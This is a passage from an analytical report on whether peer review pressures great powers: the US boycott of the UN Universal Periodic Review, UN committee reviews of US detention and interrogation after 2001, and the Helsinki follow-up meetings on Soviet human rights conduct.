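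An earlier dispute shows that a great power can also put pressure on the reviewing body. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contribution to the Council in 2017, which caused a large budget shortfall. The assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

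### Is review worthless or costly?

People commonly interpret a refusal in two ways. Some conclude that peer pressure is ineffective, since a state can refuse without a penalty. Others conclude that review must hurt governments, or they would not take the trouble to avoid it. Cuba's delegate made the second argument in November 2025, saying Washington was "afraid of the result", according to a United Nations transcript. Phil Lynch, ISHR's director, asked what Washington had to hide.

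The terms of the earlier inequality help to separate the two. Let E be what a government loses by attending, including the work, the public criticism and the published recommendations. Staying away costs it standing, S, and political harm at home, D. It refuses when

E > S + D

Suppose that a government loses 2 points of standing by refusing a review. If voters do not care, it refuses only when attending would do more than 2 points of harm. If voters reward defiance with 2 points of support, offsetting the lost standing, it refuses even when attending would do almost no harm. A boycott is therefore weak evidence that review hurts, because it may only mean that boycotting is popular or does the government little harm.

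The attendance record suggests that E is usually small. Repressive governments with poor reputations have kept coming to Geneva, and Russia came during a war. They can reject any recommendation and ask friendly governments to fill the speakers' list. If a review were very painful, more of them would have stayed away.

Standing can still matter to governments that have left or been expelled. Israel came back when its friends made staying away more damaging. Russia ran for a Council seat again in October 2023 and lost to Albania and Bulgaria. It probably would not have risked a public defeat if it cared nothing for the Council's approval.

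The American refusal is harder to interpret. The second Trump administration would probably have faced a tougher review than the first, particularly over deportations. But it announced the boycott in August 2025, before the first killings of alleged drug-runners at sea in September, so the killings cannot explain the original decision. An administration that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment could have asked for a postponement, as other governments have done, or attended and refused every recommendation. This one chose a public boycott. CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reports that it again argued in 2026 that taking part would imply support for the Council. That fits a government that expected to gain from being seen to reject the UN, though fear of criticism may have contributed.

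These cases offer little support for the claim that only powerful states can ignore review, since neither Israel nor Nicaragua is a great power. A state's power may matter more when others try to persuade it to return. Israel depended on governments that wanted it back, and it is hard to name a country with similar influence over the United States.

### What refusal has cost, and whether it has spread

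Skipping the UPR carries no formal penalty, and the visible consequences for the United States have been diplomatic. The European Union publicly regretted both absences. In 2025, China called the Council's decision "not strong enough" because it did not explicitly demand a national report. The American absence let China pose as a defender of universal review, although three years earlier it had fought to prevent a debate about its own conduct. Its state news agency, Xinhua, publicised the second absence in *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026).

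The United States has also given up a way to influence others, because it can no longer use the UPR to question China or Russia. If it complains about their records, they can reply that it refuses to have its own reviewed. Michael Posner, a former State Department official who helped direct American participation under President Obama, told Reuters that the boycott gave Iran, Russia and Sudan an excuse to do the same.

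So far they have not used it. The Council held two full sessions between the American absences. The campaign groups' statement of 29 October 2026 names only the United States and Nicaragua as states that had stopped cooperating in the current cycle. Nicaragua had a grievance of its own. It quit the Council about three weeks after Trump's order to disengage, but six months before the United States announced its UPR boycott. A year is too short to rule out imitation, however, because most governments have not been due for review in that time.

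### Preparing the fifth cycle

The Council has until its 64th session, in early 2027, to decide when the fifth cycle will start. Its president has appointed co-facilitators to consult governments and others about the process. In a report on a meeting it held in November 2025, UPR Info (2026) observed that the UPR's founders had not fully anticipated non-cooperation. It called the gap between cycles a good time to prepare for it. There are several proposals but no new rule yet.

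UPR Info proposes barring a state that refuses its own review from taking part in other states' reviews until it completes the process. This might deter a government that likes to praise its friends or criticise its rivals in Geneva. The current American administration would lose nothing, because the United States has already stopped speaking in those reviews.

Another proposal is to let governments submit recommendations in writing, so that in principle they could address a state that stayed away. But UPR Info would count a written recommendation only if the government making it also spoke during the review. If the state's absence still prevented the session, no recommendations would be valid.

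The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on the United States in early 2027, outside the UPR. In *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls on member states to ensure there are consequences. Stronger measures would probably need support from European governments, which helped shield Washington from an inquiry in 2020 and have so far only expressed regret.

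The January session is the last of the fourth cycle, and UPR Info's calendar lists no other session until November 2027. If the United States is absent a third time, it will almost certainly finish the cycle without a review, and the Council will know this before it has to settle the start of the next cycle.

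## Case history: UN expert reviews of US detention and interrogation after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States held terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba, and in secret prisons run by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Some interrogators used waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Two UN treaty bodies questioned American officials about these practices: the Committee against Torture in 2006 and 2014, and the Human Rights Committee in 2006, 2014 and 2023.

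This was probably one of the hardest tests international review has faced, because the world's strongest state was defending practices that it called vital to its security and kept largely secret. If review worked here, neither power nor secrecy could be an absolute barrier, though either could explain a failure. One case cannot show how often review works, and in this one American judges, legislators and journalists were pressing for similar changes, so the committees' own influence is hard to isolate. But the case left unusually full records, including internal legal memos, which sometimes show why officials changed course.

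### Did the treaties apply at all?

American officials argued that the treaties did not cover most of what the committees asked about, because it happened abroad and during a war. They never claimed that torture was lawful.

The argument about territory began with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a state owes rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States read this as two conditions that must both be met, so in its view the covenant did not protect a prisoner at Guantánamo or in a secret prison overseas. In the *U.S. Government's 1-year Follow-up Report to the Committee's Conclusions & Recommendations* (2007), the US State Department traced this reading to Eleanor Roosevelt, who had proposed the wording as an American delegate. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the covenant protects anyone under a state's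 jurisdiction, wherever they are. It repeated this in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), citing the International Court of Justice in support.

The UN convention against torture is worded differently, with several articles requiring a state to act in "any territory under its jurisdiction". The Committee against Torture takes this to include any place a state controls in practice, such as a military prison abroad. According to the committee's *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2006), the United States limited the phrase to its own legal territory.

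When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994, the Senate attached a reservation that limited Article 16, the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, to treatment the US Constitution already prohibited. Justice Department lawyers later used the reservation in secret memos that approved harsh interrogation abroad. The UN Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014) called these arguments "deeply flawed".

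The United States argued that because it was at war with al-Qaeda, the law of armed conflict applied instead of human rights treaties. This argument relied on *lex specialis*, the principle that a more specific law prevails over a general one. The Committee against Torture replied that the convention itself rules out war as a justification for torture.

In 2007 the US State Department claimed that the United States had no legal duty, even under the law of war, to tell the Red Cross about prisoners in secret locations or to let it visit them.

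### What the committees asked and learned

*The Committee Against Torture Urges an End to Guantánamo Detention* (Amann, 2006) reports that the State Department's legal adviser, John Bellinger, took about two dozen officials to Geneva in May 2006. According to UN Geneva (2006), when the UN Committee Against Torture asked about waterboarding, the delegation replied that the Army's interrogation manual did not list it, so it was not permitted for prisoners held by the Defense Department. This answer did not cover the CIA, which had used waterboarding. The delegation's policy on secret prisons was "no comment".

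The UN Human Rights Committee had little more success that July. In its *Concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2006), it regretted that the United States had refused to address serious allegations because they concerned intelligence operations or fell outside the covenant. Committee member Ivan Shearer told the news agency IPS that the delegation "did not admit that such places existed", referring to secret detention sites. But the committee had reliable information about the sites from elsewhere and asked the United States to close them anyway.

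By the next round of reviews, the CIA programme had ended and the committees asked mostly about accountability. In its *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report of the United States* (2014), the UN Human Rights Committee regretted that investigations had led to a "meagre" number of charges, all against low-level staff.

| Review | Main findings and requests | American position |
|---|---|---|
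| Committee against Torture, May 2006 | Secret detention is in itself a violation; stop waterboarding and similar methods; close Guantánamo; investigate senior officials | No comment on secret prisons; the law of war governs |
| Human Rights Committee, July 2006 | Close secret prisons and admit the Red Cross; bind all agencies to lawful interrogation rules; let courts review detention at Guantánamo | The covenant does not apply abroad; some information provided "out of courtesy" |
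| Human Rights Committee, March 2014 | Prosecute commanders; release the Senate's report on the CIA; speed up transfers from Guantánamo and close it | The covenant does not apply abroad |
| Committee against Torture, November 2014 | "Scant information" on the former secret prisons; end detention without charge; review how the CIA's responsibilities were handled | The convention applies in wartime and at Guantánamo |
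| Human Rights Committee, October 2023 | Much of the CIA programme is still secret; few prosecutions; no date for closing Guantánamo | The covenant does not apply abroad; the president aims to close Guantánamo |

The committees also worked slowly. The CIA programme ran from 2001 to 2008, and each committee examined the United States only once in that time, partly because the United States submitted its reports late. Its report to the Committee against Torture was more than three years overdue, and its report to the Human Rights Committee was seven years overdue.

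The United States did not become steadily more candid. *US Regresses on Torture and Guantanamo at Treaty Review* reports that the US delegation was asked more than 20 questions about torture and Guantánamo in 2023 and did not answer most of them. The article, published on the legal website Just Security, was written by a campaigner and a Guantánamo prisoner's lawyer. They were not neutral observers, because they had been in Geneva to help the committee prepare. They thought the United States had engaged more seriously ten years earlier.

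### What changed, and who can take credit

Much of what the committees asked for in 2006 did happen eventually. The dates make it possible to rule out some explanations.

| Date | Change | Main influences | Role of the UN reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | The Detainee Treatment Act bans cruel treatment of anyone in US custody, anywhere | Congress, press | No direct role |
| June 2006 | In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court applies basic Geneva Convention protections to the conflict with al-Qaeda | Courts | None visible |
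| September 2006 | The CIA's remaining prisoners go to Guantánamo, where the Red Cross can visit them | Courts, press, host governments | Small at most |
| January 2009 | Executive Order 13491 ends the CIA programme and limits all agencies to the Army's interrogation manual | Election of President Obama | Indirect at most |
| November 2014 | The United States accepts that the torture convention applies at Guantánamo and in wartime | Government lawyers, allies, Committee against Torture | Substantial |
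| December 2014 | The Senate publishes a summary of its report on the CIA | Senate | Small |
| November 2015 | Congress writes key limits from the 2009 order into law | Congress | Small |

Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act five months before the first of these reviews. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had already caused an outcry in 2004. The torture convention still mattered, because President Bush's attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, had publicly argued that Article 16 did not apply outside the United States. Congress closed that gap by banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of all prisoners in American custody, "regardless of nationality or physical location". The Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Convention Against Torture (CAT)* (2010) notes that Congress repeated the ban in the Military Commissions Act of 2006.

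The committees had no visible influence on the *Hamdan* ruling. Lawyers argued the case in March 2006, before either committee met, and the Court based its decision on American military law and the Geneva Conventions. The Human Rights Committee later welcomed the ruling.

The transfer of the CIA's prisoners looks more like a success for review. On 27 July 2006 the Human Rights Committee told the United States to close its secret prisons and admit the Red Cross. On 6 September President Bush announced that the CIA's last 14 prisoners had arrived at Guantánamo. But he wanted to put them on trial, and said that *Hamdan* had put the future of the CIA programme in question. In its 2007 reply to the committee, the State Department still defended secret detention as lawful and quoted Bush's view that the CIA programme would remain "crucial".

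Journalists and host governments had probably done more than UN reviews to make the prisons unworkable. The Washington Post reported in November 2005 that the CIA was holding prisoners in eastern Europe. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the programme had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns. It did not list UN reviews among the causes. According to Human Rights Watch (2006), the Red Cross had repeatedly asked to see secret prisoners and been turned down. It gained access to the 14 men only after their transfer, so its requests do not seem to have been decisive either.

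Obama's election explains the timing of his executive order of 22 January 2009 much better than the Human Rights Committee's 2006 findings do. He had campaigned against torture, and he issued the order on his second full day in office, more than two years after the findings. The order did come close to what the committee had asked for, and one of its stated purposes was to comply with American treaty obligations.

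Tom Malinowski, a member of the US delegation, gave a similar account in Geneva. According to the UN Committee against Torture's *Summary record of the 1264th meeting* (2014), he credited the country's democratic institutions, "including the media, the courts and Congress", with correcting the mistake. He did not mention the UN, which is notable because a diplomat addressing a UN committee had good reason to flatter it.

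Senators had already asked the White House to declassify the Senate summary, and the delegation had told the Committee against Torture that publication was near, when the committee called for its prompt release. The summary appeared less than three weeks later, so this timing, too, is misleading as evidence of the committee's influence. The full report, nearly 7,000 pages long, was still secret when the Human Rights Committee asked about it in 2023.

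The reviews may still have had a slower influence. They gave campaigners an authoritative statement that secret detention was illegal, and Amnesty International was still citing the 2006 findings in 2014. But it is hard to find a decision before November 2014 that would have gone differently without the reviews.

### How a committee's question changed a legal position

There is direct evidence that the Committee against Torture's second review, in 2014, mattered. Before the review, the committee sent Washington questions about whether the convention applied abroad and in war. These questions prompted Koh (2013), still the State Department's legal adviser, to examine the American position in *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the Convention Against Torture*. He concluded that officials could not lawfully claim that the convention never applied in either situation.

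The matter remained unsettled inside the government after the memo, until the hearing date forced a decision. A week before the hearing, Just Security (2014) quoted Koh's rule for the head of a delegation: "you don't get on a plane unless you have your instructions".

On 12 November 2014 the White House announced the new position in the *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Bernadette Meehan on the U.S. Presentation*. Meehan said that senior lawyers had considered the committee's questions and agreed on several changes as a result. Koh's internal memo opens with the same questions, which suggests that her account was more than politeness.

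The government now accepted that Article 16 applied wherever the United States "controls as a governmental authority", including Guantánamo and American ships and aircraft. It accepted that war did not suspend the convention, although the law of war would prevail where the two conflicted. It also agreed that the convention's ban on using evidence obtained by torture applied to military trials and detention reviews at Guantánamo.

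Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Bellinger (2014), in *U.S. Delegation Asserts Article 16 of Convention Against Torture Applies Outside U.S*, called the change "modest but important" and denied that it reversed what he had told the committee in 2006. In 2005 he had argued within the government that Article 16 should cover Guantánamo. According to a reply on Just Security, the Bush administration had never acknowledged in Geneva that these duties applied anywhere abroad, and no earlier administration had named a specific foreign territory where they did.

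The new test was also open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2014) thought it would exclude prisons like those the CIA had used in Poland and Afghanistan, while Just Security's analysis found this unclear. Koh had also wanted the government to accept that the convention's ban on sending people to face torture applied abroad. The White House statement did not mention this.

Koh pointed out that the change would not require the United States to act differently, because the Detainee Treatment Act and Obama's order already prohibited the same treatment. C in the inequality was therefore close to zero.

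Refusing also did the United States practical harm. Koh explained that European allies and Australia accepted some human rights duties in their operations abroad. If they handed over a prisoner to, or shared intelligence with, a country that did not, they might be helping it break the law. The resulting isolation, Koh wrote, had "hobbled our cooperation" with those allies. The European Court of Human Rights added to the pressure in July 2014, when it held Poland responsible for its part in the CIA's secret detention of two men. Even a superpower can therefore suffer practical harm when it needs other countries' help. The committee did not impose that harm, but it did give the United States a direct question and a deadline for answering it.

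In the US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010), Koh examined whether the covenant applied abroad. According to Milanovic's summary, he urged the administration to give up its view that the covenant never did. But in March 2014 a delegation led by Mary McLeod, a senior State Department lawyer, maintained that view before the Human Rights Committee. Eight months later McLeod presented the new position on the torture convention to the Committee against Torture.

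The same administration gave different answers to similar requests in the same year, so American power and the subject of national security cannot by themselves explain the difference. One possible reason is that the covenant's wording is less favourable to the committee's view. Another possible reason is that the covenant also covers killings, fair trials and privacy, so accepting that it applied abroad could have opened drone strikes and foreign surveillance to review.

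### No senior official prosecuted

Both committees have repeatedly asked the United States to hold to account those who authorised abuse, but no senior official has faced criminal charges over the CIA programme.

The American military punished some of its own members, though mostly for breaking the rules rather than for writing them. According to the US government's *One-Year Follow-up Response of the United States of America* (2016), more than 70 investigations of abuse in Afghanistan ended in courts-martial, and close to 200 in lesser penalties. But the Human Rights Committee had noted in 2006 that nobody had been sentenced for using harsh methods that superiors had approved.

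John Durham, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the treatment of 101 people allegedly abused in American custody. He opened full investigations into two deaths, and the Justice Department closed both without charges in 2012. It had also declined to charge anyone over the CIA's destruction of 92 interrogation videotapes. The Committee against Torture had information that Durham's team never interviewed some former CIA prisoners. When the committee asked about his methods, the US delegation could not describe them.

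Victims had little more success in civil courts. In cases such as that of Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that could harm national security. This limits Simmons's argument that treaties work through domestic courts and campaigners. American courts could rule on the legality of Guantánamo, which was publicly known, but secrecy kept them from ruling on much of the CIA programme.

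Prosecution would also have been much riskier than a new legal position, because it could have exposed secrets and set off a political fight over a previous government's conduct. The committees were asking for it when the White House, the Justice Department and most of Congress had little interest in pursuing it.

### Guantánamo today

The Committee against Torture called for Guantánamo's closure in 2006. The prison is still open, but it holds far fewer men.

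| Date | Prisoners |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 242 |
| November 2014 | 148 |
| November 2015 | 107 |
| November 2023 | About 30 |
| January 2025 | 15 |

Courts account for some of the decline. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention, and the government released everyone the courts ordered freed. Many more left through a government review process and agreements with countries willing to take them. The committees kept asking for faster transfers, but it is hard to tell whether they sped any up. In 2009, President Obama ordered the prison closed within a year, but Congress obstructed him. President Trump revoked that order in 2018 with one of his own, which was still in force in 2023 even though President Biden also wanted to close the prison.

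UN experts did gain better access. In 2014 the United States would let the UN's expert on torture visit only if he held no private meetings with prisoners. In early 2023 it let the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism visit, and she found that conditions amounted to cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The American delegation told the Human Rights Committee that it "respectfully but emphatically" disagreed. The Promise Institute (2023), a human rights centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, highlighted the committee's concern that medical care at the base was inadequate for men who had suffered torture.

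On 6 January 2025 the Defense Department announced that it had sent 11 Yemenis to Oman, leaving 15 prisoners at Guantánamo. Seven of the 15 were facing military commission proceedings, two had been convicted, and six had not been charged, including three whom the government had approved for transfer. Later that month President Trump ordered the government to expand a separate migrant detention centre on the base, and in February it began holding migrants at Guantánamo before deporting them.

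The Human Rights Committee asked the United States for a progress report by November 2026 on maternal health and abortion, freedom of assembly, and voting rights. It did not ask for one on detention, and its next dialogue with American officials is not due until 2031.

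## Case history: the Helsinki follow-up meetings and Soviet human rights conduct

The United States gave up almost nothing when it changed its reading of the torture convention in 2014. The Soviet Union made larger concessions in the late 1980s, releasing hundreds of political prisoners and letting tens of thousands of people emigrate while other governments reviewed its record at a Helsinki follow-up meeting. People cite this case more often than any other against the claim that great powers are immune to peer pressure. But the meetings had begun in 1977, and Soviet repression grew worse for most of the next nine years.

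### The bargain of 1975

The Final Act gave each side something it wanted. Western governments accepted the frontiers of the communist states set up in eastern Europe after the Second World War, and the communist governments recognised a long list of rights, according to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, a textbook extract. In the Act's seventh principle, every signatory promised to respect "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". Other provisions covered family reunification, travel and the flow of information between East and West.

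None of this was legally binding, and another principle ruled out intervention in a state's internal affairs. The two principles appeared to contradict each other, as LeBlanc (2002) notes in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev believed he had an understanding with Washington that the Act meant fixed borders and no interference. His government even printed the text in Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper.

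Soviet citizens could now cite promises their own government had made. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor compliance. Over six years it compiled 195 reports, which it sent to the signatories' embassies in Moscow. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania and Georgia formed similar groups. After an appeal from the Moscow group, the US Congress set up its own monitoring body, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. No other signatory had such a body, according to the congressional audit office (GAO 1985). Western diplomats therefore came to the follow-up meetings with detailed evidence from sources other than the Soviet government.

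### Belgrade, 1977–78

The KGB, the Soviet security police, made unusually few arrests of human rights activists in 1975 and 1976 because Soviet leaders did not want to endanger détente, the easing of tension with the West. By 1977 they saw the activists as a real danger and expected less from détente. That January the party leadership approved measures against Orlov and three other monitors.

Orlov and two well-known colleagues, Alexander Ginzburg and Anatoly Shcharansky, were in custody when the first follow-up meeting opened in Belgrade that October. American and western European delegates criticised the arrests, and Moscow threatened to walk out, but its delegation stayed. The Christian Science Monitor's *One decade since the Final Act* recounts that Poland, Romania and Hungary refused to join Moscow in condemning the criticism as interference. The short concluding document contained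 no new human rights commitments, but the participants agreed to meet again in Madrid.

The Belgrade meeting did not protect the prisoners. In May 1978, two months after it closed, a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Shcharansky received 13 years that July. Soviet officials had discussed when to hold these trials, according to documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, so the meeting may have affected the timing. According to Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009), the repression left monitoring groups with much worse prospects, and Americans founded Helsinki Watch to fill the gap.

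Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 29,000 in 1978 to a record 51,320 in 1979, even as the government imprisoned people who reported on its conduct.

### Madrid, 1980–83

The second meeting opened in November 1980 in a much worse political climate. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and banished Andrei Sakharov, its most prominent dissident, from Moscow. In August it had also resumed jamming several Western radio stations.

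Delegates in Madrid spent most of their time on human rights. They suspended the talks for nine months in 1982 over martial law in Poland, but reached an agreement the following year. The concluding document contained stronger provisions on trade unions, family reunification and access to foreign embassies, and scheduled seven specialist meetings, according to the US Department of State's *Eighteenth Semiannual Report on the Implementation of the Helsinki Final Act* (1985).

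While the Soviet delegation negotiated these promises, Soviet courts sentenced at least five more members of the Moscow Helsinki Group. The last three members still free disbanded the group in September 1982. Arrests and sentences of activists across the country rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983, the year Moscow accepted the Madrid document.

The emigration figures come from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group. The Jewish news agency JTA reported them in *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* (1987), *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* (1987) and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*.

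| Year | Jewish emigrants | Follow-up meeting | Other Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 29,000 | Belgrade ends | Orlov and Shcharansky sentenced |
| 1979 | 51,320 | | Arrests of activists rise |
| 1980 | 21,471 | Madrid opens | Sakharov banished; jamming resumes |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Madrid | More Helsinki monitors sentenced |
| 1982 | 2,688 | Madrid suspended | Moscow Helsinki Group disbands |
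| 1984 | 896 | | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | | |
| 1986 | 914 | Vienna opens | Orlov freed; another monitor dies in prison |
| 1987 | 8,155 | Vienna | First mass release of prisoners |
| 1988 | About 19,000 | Vienna | Jamming ends |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Vienna ends | Most listed prisoners now free |

Other counts differ slightly. An intergovernmental migration committee recorded 8,011 departures in 1987, for example, but the trend is the same.

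Many people blamed the fall in Jewish emigration on the dispute over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Researchers at the National Conference thought Soviet leaders had decided on cuts in the summer of 1979, before the invasion, according to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. But 4,145 Jews left that December, close to the monthly average for the year, so most of the fall came after that month.

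Western governments saw little progress for several years after Madrid. In mid-1985 the British government still found Soviet attitudes to human rights "negative", according to Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament. Five specialist conferences had been held by the time the Vienna meeting opened, but only the one in Stockholm, on military inspections and notice of exercises, produced results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Speeches End, Hard Job Begins at Helsinki Review Talks*.

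### Vienna, 1986–89

The first signs of change came shortly before the third meeting. On 22 September 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since the previous year, discussed a possible summit in Reykjavik with senior colleagues. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev took notes, published as *Notes from the Politburo Session*. President Reagan had agreed to come if Moscow settled the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, and responded well to a list of dissidents. Gorbachev thought the summit would be "very useful". He told his colleagues that they had "swallowed" a list of 25 people, and that Orlov should go free within a month. Three days later the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, discussed political prisoners more generally.

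The Vienna meeting opened on 4 November. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze surprised the delegates by proposing a conference on humanitarian questions in Moscow. JTA's *Gorbachev's Potemkin Villages* called the proposal a façade and noted that Shevardnadze had not said whether dissidents could meet the delegates. In December, Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, died in prison after a long hunger strike. According to an editor's note in the Bukovsky Archive's *Political Prisoners & State criminals* (2016), his death disrupted the KGB's leisurely review of prisoners' cases.

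The first mass release of political prisoners began in February 1987. The Soviet Foreign Ministry put the number at 140, according to Vesti iz SSSR's *Release of a large group of political prisoners (February 1987)* (2019). Time's *Soviet Union Sounds of Freedom* reported that up to 280 of at least 750 prisoners might go free. Warren Zimmermann, the chief American delegate, testified that by early 1989 the Soviet Union had released more than 600 of the roughly 750 prisoners on an American list, including every Helsinki monitor, and had stopped jamming foreign radio. His testimony appears in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1989).

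Counts of political prisoners depend on who qualifies, and some estimates from around 1980 reached 10,000, so only changes within a single list are informative. Amnesty International's list, which was separate from the American one, shrank similarly, from 600 names to about 90 in the three years to July 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Attitude Toward Rights Much Better, Global Body Asserts* (1989).

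### The price of a conference in Moscow

The follow-up meetings made decisions by consensus, so any participant could block the Moscow conference. The Soviet government badly wanted the conference as a sign that other countries trusted its reforms. It also wanted new talks on conventional forces in Europe, which Western governments tied to the release of prisoners and freer movement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Stress Rights in Arms Talks, West Tells East Bloc*.

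Linkage of this kind adds a term to the earlier inequality. A government now changes course when

q × (M + S + D) + B > C

B is the value of a benefit that others will grant only if the government complies. In the earlier example of a great power on an ordinary subject, criticism was worth 3.6 and the burden of compliance was 5, so a benefit worth more than 1.4 would change the result.

The United States, Britain and Canada held out longest, agreeing to the Moscow conference only a few days before the Vienna meeting closed in January 1989. Britain had made its attendance in Moscow depend on progress in Vienna, and the Americans had a list of names to check that progress against. Zimmermann testified that Washington had relied on what the Soviet Union had already done about prisoners, emigration and jamming, and on assurances Gorbachev gave in a speech at the UN. He thought that Western leverage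 had peaked and that Moscow might offer less if the talks dragged on.

The three governments kept some leverage because the Moscow conference was not until 1991. According to *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE* (Zagorski 2006), they would attend only if the Soviet Union freed all political prisoners, dealt favourably with old emigration requests, put its new policies into law and admitted independent human rights groups. The Vienna document also let any participant raise an individual case with any other at any time. Before this provision, smaller countries had often been unable to get a hearing in Moscow.

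### Resistance inside the Soviet government

Zagorski's account draws on his own journal of the Soviet preparations. On 24 January 1989 the Politburo recommended that ministries apply the Vienna commitments at once, without waiting for new laws. A few hours later, someone removed that recommendation from the version due to be read on the evening news, and Shevardnadze had to intervene to restore it.

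That May, an Interior Ministry official refused to let Soviet activists travel to the first of the new human rights conferences, in Paris, because they had no private invitations. He gave way after a long argument, partly because of the Politburo's recommendation, but few activists reached Paris.

Officials also reviewed 1,855 previously blocked emigration requests and approved 1,556 (84%). Requests refused on grounds of state secrecy went to a parliamentary committee. Reformers wanted to limit secrecy bans on emigration to five years, but the Defence Ministry and the arms industry's ministries fought this. The emigration law did not pass until May 1991, and its start date was then postponed to 1993. Resistance was strongest where officials could argue that military secrets were at stake, which supports the claim that peer pressure is limited in national security matters.

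The KGB also resisted on the issue of political prisoners. In April 1989 its representative told other officials that only four remained, while a Foreign Ministry department counted 22. Richard Schifter, an American assistant secretary of state, then arrived with a list of 50. The department privately accepted his list as accurate, so the outside reviewers had better information than parts of the Soviet government.

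The Soviet government, including its reformers, was more willing to free its critics than to let them organise. In December 1987, during the Vienna meeting, Shevardnadze and his ally Alexander Yakovlev joined the head of the KGB in signing a report on how to obstruct an independent human rights seminar in Moscow. The seminar's organisers wanted international monitoring of the Helsinki commitments, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Stop "human rights" seminar* (2017).

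### Who deserves the credit?

Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) argues that the Final Act changed what East and West negotiated about, gave opposition movements a common platform, and contributed directly to the end of communism in eastern Europe. Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) traces how activists, politicians and diplomats kept attention on human rights across borders. It treats the releases and exit visas as steps Gorbachev took to secure the Moscow conference, but calls the Helsinki process only "one factor" in his thinking.

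In a review, Bloed (2023) writes that Snyder's book may slightly overestimate the activists' role under Gorbachev. Moscow was also seeking Western support for its conference when it invited Helsinki Watch to visit, so the invitation does not prove that the group had influenced Soviet policy.

Other explanations give more weight to events outside the follow-up meetings. The most direct evidence, the September 1986 notes, supports an explanation based on bargaining between the superpowers. Six weeks before the Vienna meeting opened, Gorbachev agreed to free Orlov to secure a summit with Reagan. In USIP's *Human Rights, Perestroika, and the End of the Cold War*, Schifter and his Soviet counterpart Anatoly Adamishin likewise describe how their own talks helped to free prisoners and increase emigration. A case from 1989 supports the same view. Britain used the new Vienna procedure to ask why Georgy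 Samoilovich, who had cancer, could not travel for treatment. The KGB refused him again, and he got permission only after the British raised his case with Gorbachev, shortly before the Soviet leader visited London.

Yet these explanations are hard to separate from Helsinki. Orlov was valuable in a superpower bargain partly because his Helsinki work had made him famous abroad. Economic trouble may explain why Gorbachev wanted arms cuts and better relations with the West, but not why Western governments asked for the release of prisoners in return.

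American trade law is a weaker explanation. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, in force since 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. It applied both in 1979, when 51,320 Jews left, and in 1984, when 896 did, so the law alone cannot explain such swings. It may have mattered more when Moscow could realistically hope for better trade terms, but it offered no reward for freeing prisoners or ending radio jamming.

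Zimmermann had good reason to praise his own negotiations, but he testified that Western pressure in Vienna "was not the main incentive" for the changes. He also considered the constant public exposure a factor.

Czechoslovakia and Romania faced the same criticism at the same meeting as the Soviet Union but resisted it more. A month after signing the Vienna document, Czechoslovakia sentenced the playwright Václav Havel to nine months in prison for taking part in a peaceful demonstration. Romania announced as the meeting closed that it did not consider itself bound by parts of the text. Both countries were far weaker than the Soviet Union, so power cannot explain their greater resistance. Unlike the Soviet Union, neither had a reforming leader or was asking the West for a prestigious conference, which helps to explain the difference.

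Soviet activists supplied evidence, groups abroad publicised it, and Western governments kept raising the subject for more than a decade. All of these efforts had begun by 1980, when Soviet conduct was getting worse. By late 1986 the Soviet Union also had a leader who wanted acceptance abroad, and the West could offer or withhold things he valued. This timing suggests that criticism alone was not enough. The earlier criticism may still have helped, because without it Western negotiators might have had no list of names and no agreed standard to cite.

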